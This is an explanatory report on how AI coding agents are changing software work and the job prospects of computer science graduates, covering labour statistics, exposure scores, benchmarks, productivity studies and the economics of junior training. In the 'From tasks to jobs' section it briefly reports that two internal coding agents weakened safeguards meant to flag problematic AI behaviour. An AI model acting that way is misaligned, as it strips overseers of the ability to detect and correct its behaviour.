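# AI automation of software work and the career prospects of computer science graduates

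## What jobs do computer science graduates take, and how did that market turn?

In the United States, a computer science degree long led reliably to well-paid work. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in the Associated Press article *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, report that some students in the hiring boom of the early 2020s had job offers before they had applied anywhere. Employers have since cut back on young software workers, and over the same years AI systems have come to write much of the code that beginners used to write. Economists disagree about how much of the cutback AI caused. They disagree partly about facts, but a surprising amount of the disagreement is about definitions, such as who counts as a programmer or when a graduate counts as unemployed.

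### The degree and the jobs

Computer science students learn to program, but programming takes up less of the course than outsiders tend to expect. Much of the rest covers algorithms (step-by-step methods for solving a problem, and the mathematics of how long they take), databases, networks, operating systems and a fair amount of discrete mathematics. Programming languages change over time, but according to *Computer Programmers*, a page in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' career handbook, the degree equips students to learn new ones easily. Students also practise writing, testing and repairing code much as they will at work, according to the same page.

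Most software jobs are for software developers, who held about 1.7 million US jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Their median wage was $135,980, compared with $50,980 for all workers. Developers find out what users need, design a system to provide it, plan how its parts will fit together and keep it running. Testers, who held 187,600 jobs, draw up test plans, run them and report defects. Other graduates become data scientists, database administrators, network and server administrators, or information security analysts, who protect an organisation's systems from attack. Computer support specialists help users with technical problems and earn a median of $62,890, less than half what developers earn. Most developers don't work for what the public thinks of as tech companies. Firms that design computer systems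 for clients employ 29% of them, banks and insurers 11%, and software publishers only 10%.

US statisticians count computer programmers separately from software developers. Officially, developers design software and programmers turn the design into instructions that a computer can follow, but this is an older division of labour that few workplaces now keep to strictly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that the duties overlap in some businesses, and the *Computer Programmers* entry in O*NET OnLine, the Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists "Java Developer" as a sample job title. The category is small, with 121,200 jobs in 2024, about one for every fourteen developers.

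The distinction between programmers and developers matters because employment in the two occupations can move in different directions. The Bureau expects programmer jobs to shrink by 6% between 2024 and 2034, partly because firms will automate repetitive coding and partly because developers will take over some of the harder programming. It expects developer jobs to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035. A reported decline in programmer jobs may therefore describe only a small part of the market, and some of that decline may reflect a change of job title.

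### The boom and the turn

The number of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates tripled over a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024, Hollingsworth and Forster report.

The usual gauge of demand is an index of job advertisements on the site Indeed. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes it as FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, with 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic, set at 100. Software postings had more than doubled by their peak in early 2022, a bigger boom than in any other field examined in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). The fall was just as exceptional. On 7 February 2025 the index stood at 66, about two-thirds below its peak.

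Software job postings then partly recovered. In mid-2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that they had risen almost 15% since late February 2025, while postings of all kinds had fallen 7%. Software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, so beginners gained little from it. Software's share of all postings was rising in most of the large economies that Indeed tracks, but not in Germany or France.

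The recovery may have stopped by the autumn. In October, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) still put the shortfall at roughly 27.5%. In November, Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026) found that demand for engineers "has stalled". That analysis uses openings at about 9,000 tech companies worldwide and US hiring records, so it covers a different part of the market from Indeed's.

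The wider US job market was stronger. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026), and openings of all kinds had reached 7.7 million in October (Inside INdiana Business, *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024*, 2026). Recent computer science and computer engineering graduates, meanwhile, had an unemployment rate of around 7.1% in the Associated Press analysis. The software job market in particular had weakened, though how much depends on the starting point. It is about a quarter smaller than in early 2020 and has collapsed since early 2022, but the 2022 peak was abnormal and so is a poor standard for what a graduate could ordinarily expect.

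### How researchers score exposure to AI

To find out whether AI contributed to this, economists need to know which jobs it could affect. They use a score called AI exposure, which measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is being used for. The score does not predict job losses.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the most widely cited scores. Most of its authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The study uses O*NET, which breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 judged whether a language model would let a worker finish each task in half the time or less, at the same quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone is enough, 0.5 if the saving requires further software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double.

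Six of the tasks that O*NET lists for computer programmers show the arithmetic. The ratings and weights here are illustrative.

| Task | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and rewrite programs | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct errors and recheck the program | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Conduct trial runs | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Consult managers and engineers to clarify what the program is for | 0 | 2 | 0 |
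| Write manuals for users | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Train subordinates | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **10** | **6** |

The exposure score is 6 divided by 10, or 0.6. It would be 0.5 if the trial runs were left out because the extra software does not exist yet, and 0.7 if they counted in full. Eloundou and colleagues publish all three versions of the score, so two studies can cite the same paper and use different numbers.

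A score of 0.6 means that AI could greatly speed up a good part of the work, not that a firm can do without six programmers in ten. With that speedup, the firm might employ fewer programmers or order more software. The method also assumes that tasks can be separated, but fast coding is of little use if nobody has worked out what the program is for. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their analysis would largely fail if occupations do not break down into tasks this way. The ratings are also uncertain, since people and GPT-4 agreed only about 66% of the time under the half-weight version.

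The exposure scores are also old. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which Yin and colleagues gave the same rubric to three newer AI models and found that average exposure differed 3.6-fold. The scores differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work.

One remedy is to measure what people use AI for. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, counts a task as covered only if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Use in which people hand over the task entirely gets full weight, and use in which they work on it with the AI gets half. In March 2026, computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%. Coverage for computing and mathematical jobs as a group was 33%, although the older ratings imply that AI could speed up 94% of their tasks. Cooks and dishwashers scored zero,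 but the measure covers only chatbot use, not what kitchen robots might do.

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. It combines five sets of scores, including the two above, and sorts occupations into four groups from "low" to "very high". The groups are relative, so a "very high" occupation is more exposed than others, but by an unstated amount. Web developers are among the 206 occupations in the top group, yet TechInformed points out that the Bureau expects their number to grow by nearly 4% by 2035.

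### Employment, hiring, unemployment and underemployment

If AI did reduce the demand for beginners, the effect might not appear in the unemployment rate, which is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job. The rate leaves out graduates who stop looking and go back to university, and it counts those who take jobs in cafés as employed. Underemployment, which means working in a job that does not usually require the degree one holds, includes the graduates in cafés. The New York Federal Reserve tracks it with O*NET data, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* explains.

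Take 100 new graduates in a strong year and 100 in a weak one. The numbers are invented.

| | Strong year | Weak year |
|---|---|---|
| Software job | 60 | 40 |
| Other job that requires a degree | 20 | 22 |
| Job that does not require a degree | 10 | 22 |
| No job, looking for one | 5 | 4 |
| Further study, not looking | 5 | 12 |
| Unemployment rate | 5.3% (5 of 95) | 4.5% (4 of 88) |
| Underemployment, as a share of those in work | 11% (10 of 90) | 26% (22 of 84) |

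Software firms hired a third fewer graduates, but graduate unemployment fell. Instead, underemployment more than doubled and more graduates went back to study.

Employment in the occupation changes by the number of hires minus the number of separations, which are all departures from a firm by resignation, dismissal or retirement. If 50 software workers leave each year and firms hire only 40, the workforce shrinks by ten, even with no layoffs. Displacement, a fall in demand for people's work because a machine does it, can therefore happen entirely through reduced hiring.

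New graduates are also hard to track in the Current Population Survey, the main US household survey, because it sorts unemployed people by their previous job and many graduates have never had one. Anthropic therefore measured how often workers aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in occupations exposed to AI, as well as how many were unemployed.

### Before and after, and when "after" begins

A fall in hiring after AI arrives is weak evidence that AI caused it, because many other things changed at the same time. Researchers usually address this with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. If employment of young workers falls by 12% in exposed occupations and by 5% in unexposed ones, they treat the 5% as the decline common to both groups and attribute the remaining 7 percentage points to AI exposure.

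The subtraction is reliable only if unemployment in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which isn't always the case. Anthropic found that during the pandemic, unemployment rose far more among workers with little exposure to AI, who tend to have in-person jobs. A careless reader comparing the groups across 2020 would have concluded that exposure to AI protects people from unemployment. The method also can't detect harm that falls on both groups equally, and it misses small effects. Anthropic estimated that its test could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point.

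Researchers therefore look for a pre-trend, a gap between the groups that was already opening before the event. Software has one, since vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI began to fall before ChatGPT was released, as Indeed Hiring Lab acknowledges. A study that measures the decline from the market's peak in May 2022 attributes to AI six months of decline that ChatGPT cannot have caused.

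The choice of date also matters for later years, because the tools changed in kind. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The code-hosting site GitHub launched Copilot for Business, a version of its AI tool that companies could buy for whole teams, in December 2022 and made it more widely available in February 2023. Copilot was then a coding assistant, which suggests or explains code while a person writes the program and decides what to keep. Coding agents, which carry out a whole programming task and run and correct their own code, became widely available only in 2025. Anthropic launched Claude Code on 24 February of that year. By October 2026, agents were involved in one in three pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on GitHub, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier, according to Tech Times UK.

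Nearly all of the fall in job postings came before coding agents were generally available, when software firms had AI assistants at most. Postings began to recover at about the time the agents arrived. Indeed Hiring Lab finds that coincidence hard to ignore but does not treat it as proof that AI caused the recovery.

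## How much of a programmer's work can AI do?

At the end of 2026, coding agents can usually write a working program from a clear description. They do much worse when the description is vague, or when a change has to fit into a large program that other people will maintain. Much professional programming is like this, so the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much of the job it can do.

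### The parts of the job

Before a change to a program reaches its users, someone has to find out what they want, design a solution, write the code and test it. A colleague then reviews the code, the team deploys it (puts it into service), and somebody repairs whatever breaks.

AI is best at writing code. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries and found that 80% used generative AI regularly, most often to write or complete code. On some well-defined problems, agents now beat experts. For a test named FrontierCS 2, researchers at UC Berkeley took 48 published computer science papers and deleted the code behind each paper's main contribution. Agents then had five hours, without internet access, to write something better, so the goal was clear in every case. *AI Agents Beat Published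 Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded for 28 of the 48 papers.

Goals are rarely that clear at the start of a software project. According to *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, models have trouble working out what a user wants and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change. They also miss unwritten constraints, such as a project's conventions or the expectation that programmers will reuse existing code. An agent can draft requirements or propose a design, but someone who knows the users and the program still has to judge whether it is right.

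Agents routinely run tests and write new ones, though the new tests would not always catch a real fault. They can also review code. While Cognition was preparing its benchmark, an agent auditing the tasks found a security hole in a published open-source program, and the company reported it to the maintainers after people confirmed it. A typical mistake in agents' repairs is to fix a fault where the user reported it but leave the same fault in a neighbouring part of the program.

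People keep the final decision most often at deployment. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline (a chain of automated processing steps), fixed it and tested the fix. Claude then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

Estimates of AI's share of programmers' work depend on what they count. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, 2026) describes AI-generated code as becoming the "dominant path to production". The GitHub figure of one pull request in three covers every change in which an agent was involved, however little of it the agent wrote. Anthropic has tried to measure work instead of code. According to The Rundown AI, the company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means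 that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by the time they would take a person, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. By this estimate, people still led about three-quarters of the work at a company that builds the models and uses them heavily.

### How a coding agent works

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, known as a scaffold or harness, as DeepLearning.AI's *When Agents Train Algorithms* explains. The model only produces text. The harness treats some of that text as commands, carries them out and passes the results back to the model as more text. Suppose that an online shop charges some customers twice for delivery after they change their address. An agent might handle the complaint like this:

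1. The harness sends the model the complaint, the project's written instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model asks for a search of the code for delivery charges. The harness runs the search and adds the results to what the model will read next.
3. After reading a few files, the model writes a test that changes an address and checks the bill. The test fails, which confirms the fault.
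4. The model writes a correction, and the harness runs all the tests again. If one fails, the error message goes back to the model, which tries something else.
5. Once the tests pass, or the agent reaches a limit on time or money, it stops and submits the change for a person to review.

The fourth step, which the older assistants lack, lets an agent find many of its own mistakes, but only those that a test can reveal. If the shop deliberately charges twice for an order that goes to two addresses, and no test covers that rule, the agent may remove the second charge and still pass every test.

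Training adds to the imbalance. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

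### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Many coding benchmarks have counted a task as solved if the agent's code passed a set of tests. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked more closely at agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that nobody could use without changes, because its formatting, tests or general quality fell short. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of a larger set of changes written by agents, all of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, then a standard benchmark. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism.

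FrontierCode applies the maintainer's standard directly. In each task, an agent works alone in an isolated computing environment to solve one problem in a real open-source project, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. For version 2.0, released in October 2026, more than 20 experienced developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, and wrote the grading criteria. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, while other changes earn a weighted total for the criteria they meet. The new tasks are also bigger, with reference solutions that alter 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1.

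| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 were about ten points apart on the older version and are 28 points apart on the newer one. Models that perform similarly on small tasks can evidently differ a lot on large ones. The best score has risen since October. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November.

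A change can meet every blocking criterion and still lose marks elsewhere, so that score is not the percentage of changes a maintainer would accept. The share that meets every blocking criterion must be at least as high as the score. The tasks are also deliberately hard, so an agent would probably do better on a typical week's work. Still, a firm that accepted the best model's output on such tasks without review would take in a lot of unacceptable code.

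### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. People and models attempt the same tasks. METR then fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as the time *t* that a person needs goes up:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

The numbers *a* and *b* come from the model's results. The 50% time horizon is e^(a/b), the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is shorter. If *b* were 1, it would be a quarter as long, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would complete four in five tasks that take a person about ten hours. As METR (2026) points out, two numbers are too few to fit both ends of the curve separately, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement.

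Horizons grew quickly in 2026. In January the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

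The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the estimated length of each horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same tenfold increase in the horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

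Models also did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks from its researchers' daily work without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so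 some of the improvement may come from people learning which tasks to hand over.

These rates are far below what METR's chart might suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time and found that estimates derived from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as the lengths in OpenAI's own data. Some of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since work inside a company depends on a great deal that no benchmark includes. OpenAI's figures give students a better idea of what agents can do in an actual job, although AI research is not a typical software job.

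### Do programmers get more done?

The first experiments tested assistants. In May and June 2022, Peng and colleagues (2023) had 95 professional programmers write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those who had GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those who didn't. Everyone did the same short task from scratch, and assistants are well suited to such tasks.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues followed with field experiments in ordinary work, giving Copilot to randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company (*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, 2024). Across 4,867 developers, those with access completed about 26% more tasks, with a wide margin of error, and less experienced developers gained the most. The researchers counted pull requests as completed tasks, so they measured how many changes developers submitted but not whether the changes were as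 good.

By contrast, AI slowed developers down in METR's trial of early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took about 20% longer with AI, even though they believed it had made them faster. Giray and colleagues note in their review of the research that the developers spent less time writing code but more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output.

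People still cite that result, but the tools tested are now well out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do some of their work without AI. If those who refused were the ones who gained most from AI, the trial would understate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It concluded that the data were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect.

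METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot experiment in November 2026, avoided the refusals by giving everyone AI and varying the model. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those who used Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that users of the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. The gain over working without AI is presumably larger, but the pilot didn't measure it. The speed of a program is also unusually easy to check, so the gain may differ on other tasks.

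METR has also tried to measure the effect on a whole company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate can't be converted into output per programmer, because the pace at which models improve depends on much besides programming.

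For ordinary software firms, the best evidence is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). It covers 300 million records of work at 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendar entries. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare those that had just adopted them with those that had not yet. Assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but neither the firms' software output nor their employment changed to match. Code review was the obstacle with agents. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

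*AI coding agents can modernize research software*, a 2026 article in The Decoder, describes eight cases in which OpenAI and several academic groups used agents to update old research software. According to the article, much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results. The Rundown AI also reported that year that OpenAI's own researchers complain of "AI slop".

### From tasks to jobs

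How much labour an agent saves depends on the time people spend instructing it and checking its work, as well as on its success rate. Suppose that a task takes a programmer three hours, that explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 45 minutes, and that the programmer does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. With a success rate of 23%, OpenAI's figure for March, the average time is 0.75 + 0.77 × 3 = 3.06 hours, slightly longer than without the agent. With October's 46%, it is 0.75 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.37 hours, a saving of about a fifth. The 45 minutes is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. METR likewise says that nobody can convert time horizons into a speed-up without knowing how long people spend prompting, waiting and checking.

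The saving is even smaller when measured across the whole job. Here is a hypothetical working week before and after a programmer starts using an agent.

| Activity | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what users want, and design | 12 | 12 |
| Writing code, or instructing the agent | 14 | 3 |
| Testing and repair | 6 | 4 |
| Review | 4 | 9 |
| Deployment and meetings | 4 | 4 |
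| **Total** | **40** | **32** |

The time spent writing code falls by nearly four-fifths, but the week's total work falls by only one-fifth. The firm could then employ a fifth fewer programmers or produce a quarter more software with the ones it has. The choice depends on how much more software its customers want.

Better agents will cut the hours spent on review, but some checking will remain because someone has to be accountable for the result. A bank is responsible for failed payments even if a model caused the failure. Agents also do things that nobody intended. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, EconoTimes reports. A firm that lets agents change important systems needs people who know enough to notice such actions and have the authority to stop them.

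Much of what a programmer needs to know about an old system is not in the code, such as why an earlier team built it in a certain way, which business rule a strange-looking line enforces, and which other systems will fail if the code changes. Giray and colleagues list business logic, the history of a program's design and team conventions among the things that AI tools struggle to take into account. A firm can write more of this down for its AI agents, but that takes work, and the people who could do it may have left.

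Some heavy users nevertheless value agents highly. In a survey of 101 people for OpenAI's report, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI. The choice was hypothetical, and OpenAI's researchers use agents unusually heavily. The median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, more than four times the median American software developer's daily pay. Most ordinary software firms could not justify spending that much, so they are unlikely to get as much from agents as OpenAI does.

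## Why might AI cut junior jobs while sparing senior ones?

If customers want enough extra software, the profession can grow even though AI makes each programmer more productive. Juniors can still lose work, because they spend more of their time than seniors do on tasks that AI does well. Employers have traditionally relied on the value of those tasks to cover the cost of training juniors.

### How much more software would customers buy?

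Economists describe customers' response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Call it e, and suppose that AI multiplies each programmer's output by A. A given amount of software then takes 1/A as much labour. If labour is the only cost and competition makes firms pass on the whole saving, the price also falls to 1/A of its old level, and customers buy A^e times as much. Employment changes by the growth in sales multiplied by the labour that each sale now takes:

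employment after ÷ employment before = A^e × 1/A = A^(e−1)

If programmers become 50% more productive, so that A is 1.5, the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity (e) | Software sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% |
| 1 | +50% | no change |
| 2 | +125% | +50% |

In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the extreme case of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten a day and customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs. Economists call the opposite outcome the Jevons paradox, after Jevons's nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines increased coal consumption.

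The formula's assumptions make its employment forecast more favourable to workers. If labour is only half the cost of software and the other half stays the same per unit, the price falls by a sixth instead of a third. With an elasticity of 2, sales then rise by 44% and employment falls by 4%, whereas the simple formula gives a 50% rise in employment. Firms may also keep part of the saving as profit. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that cheaper output creates jobs only if technology cannot easily replace the workers. Extra demand does little for programmers if agents write all the extra software by themselves.

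A must also measure software that customers can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of AI tools, from autocompletion to autonomous agents. Together the tools raised commits (saved changes to code) by 180% but releases by only 30%, because people still had to do other steps. With an elasticity of 0.5, the predicted fall in employment is 40% if A is measured by commits, but 12% if it is measured by releases.

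The elasticity for software is still an open empirical question, according to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), but the indirect evidence is fairly encouraging. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) divides price-adjusted US software output by the number of developers. Output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, and the US has gained more than 400,000 developers since ChatGPT appeared.

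The price elasticity of demand is harder to estimate than these growth rates. If prices fell as fast as productivity recently grew, and this explained all the growth in output, the elasticity would be about 1.5. But people also bought more software because they had more money and more devices to run it on. If these factors account for four of the 9.3 percentage points of output growth, the elasticity is about 0.9, and productivity growth alone would have reduced employment slightly.

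The elasticity can also fall once buyers have most of what they want, as Bessen says happened with cloth. Machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make cloth during the nineteenth century, yet textile employment kept growing for decades because so many more people bought cloth as it became cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had about as much cloth as they wanted, and lower prices no longer increased demand much. Bessen doubts that software is near that point and thinks mass unemployment among developers is unlikely soon.

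### Juniors and seniors in the same firm

Total employment can hide opposite changes for juniors and seniors. In a hypothetical firm, juniors spend 70% of their time writing and debugging code, and seniors spend 25%. AI removes 60% of this work for both groups, and the firm's output grows by 20%.

| | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Hours before | 100 | 100 |
| Implementation hours | 70 | 25 |
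| Hours that AI removes | 42 | 15 |
| Hours left for the same output | 58 | 85 |
| Hours for 20% more output | 69.6 | 102 |
| **Change** | **−30%** | **+2%** |

AI is equally good at juniors' and seniors' implementation work here, so the difference comes entirely from how each group spends its time. Output would have to grow by 18% to keep the seniors fully employed and by 72% to keep the juniors fully employed.

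If everyone earns the same hourly wage, A for the whole firm is 200 ÷ 143, or about 1.4. By the demand formula, output growth of 20% then implies an elasticity of only about 0.5. With an elasticity of 1, junior hours fall by 19% and senior hours rise by 19%. With an elasticity of 2, demand grows enough that junior hours rise too, by 13%, while senior hours rise by 66%.

The example also assumes that everyone keeps their old tasks. Chen and Stratton found that code reviews took longer at firms that adopted agents. If checking AI's work adds ten hours to the seniors' 85, their hours rise by 14% instead of 2%. If seniors also take over the implementation that AI leaves to juniors, junior hours fall by 64%. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) call such shifts reallocation and find that firms hired fewer junior software engineers after adopting Copilot.

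Having a variety of tasks protects seniors in another way. Imas points out that a firm that automates one of a worker's twenty tasks still needs somebody for the other nineteen, so it has less reason to pay for the automation. The worker may even become more valuable. Imas uses a model by the economists Gans and Goldfarb in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply together, because one bad step can ruin the product. If a senior divides the week equally among four tasks and AI takes over one, the other three each get a third more time. If their quality rises in proportion, together they contribute (4/3)³, or about 2.4 times as much as before. The final product then improves as long as AI does its task more than about 42% as well as the senior did. The assumption of proportionality is optimistic, since spending a third longer on a design rarely makes it a third better.

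### Codified and tacit knowledge

New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, which can be written down and taught from texts, such as standard algorithms and the rules of a programming language. Senior engineers have more tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, such as a sense of which shortcuts will cause trouble in two years. Language models learn largely from text, so they compete more directly with new graduates than with senior engineers.

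*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) illustrates the difference with investment banking. Filling in a financial model is largely standard procedure, but it takes judgment to choose the right model and notice what the procedure doesn't cover. *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, describes a "supervision threshold". Workers below it compete with AI because they can't tell when it is wrong. Those above it can catch errors such as a subtle security fault in generated code, so they can use AI to apply their judgment to far more work.

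This argument is more reliable for the present than for the future, because AI systems also learn from examples and from trial and error, so they can pick up skills that nobody has written down. Garicano expects the threshold to keep rising. A senior whose advantage is knowing one company's old system is probably safer than one whose advantage is ten years of practice with a popular programming language.

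### Why larger gains for novices may not mean more jobs

Early experiments with coding assistants suggested the opposite. In field experiments by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, less experienced developers gained the most. If AI brings beginners close to the level of experts, firms might hire more beginners, who are cheaper. Autor (2024) makes a prominent case for this optimism in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, based on the idea that AI can offer many more workers the kind of expertise that used to take years of experience.

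But those experiments gave AI to people who already had jobs and measured their output, not how many such workers the firm would want afterwards. Suppose a firm has 210 routine tasks a week and each junior completes five, so it employs 42 juniors. With an assistant, each junior completes seven, a gain of 40%, and the firm needs 30. If an agent then does half the tasks alone, the firm needs 15. An experiment that studied only the remaining juniors would still show a 40% productivity gain.

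Extra sales could make up the loss, but when the elasticity of demand is below 1, employment falls more the more productivity rises. The optimists' case is stronger if firms can give novices work that used to require a senior, but novices would need to recognise AI's mistakes, the skill they are most likely to lack. Ide cites US studies in which junior employment fell relative to senior employment as AI spread, although findings from other countries are more mixed.

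### Who pays for training?

Firms have long had a reason to train too few people. As the economist Gary Becker pointed out, a rival can hire a worker away once a firm has taught them a general skill. Employers recover the cost of training by having trainees do routine work while they learn. In Garicano's example, a law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's review of contracts. If AI does the review, the firm still pays to train the associate but loses the income that covered the cost.

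Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when this arrangement survives. They divide the output of a fully trained worker by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above about 2.718 (Euler's number), the career is certain to be at least as profitable as before AI. Below that, seniors have less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make the career path collapse.

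Suppose that the novice at the margin produces $50,000 worth of work a year and a trained expert with AI produces $200,000. The ratio is 4, and training is safe. If better AI raises the figures to $100,000 and $240,000, the ratio falls to 2.4 and training is no longer guaranteed, even though the expert is more productive than before. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes this as a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling. To know which is rising faster, a firm would have to track what AI produces alone and what its experts produce with AI.

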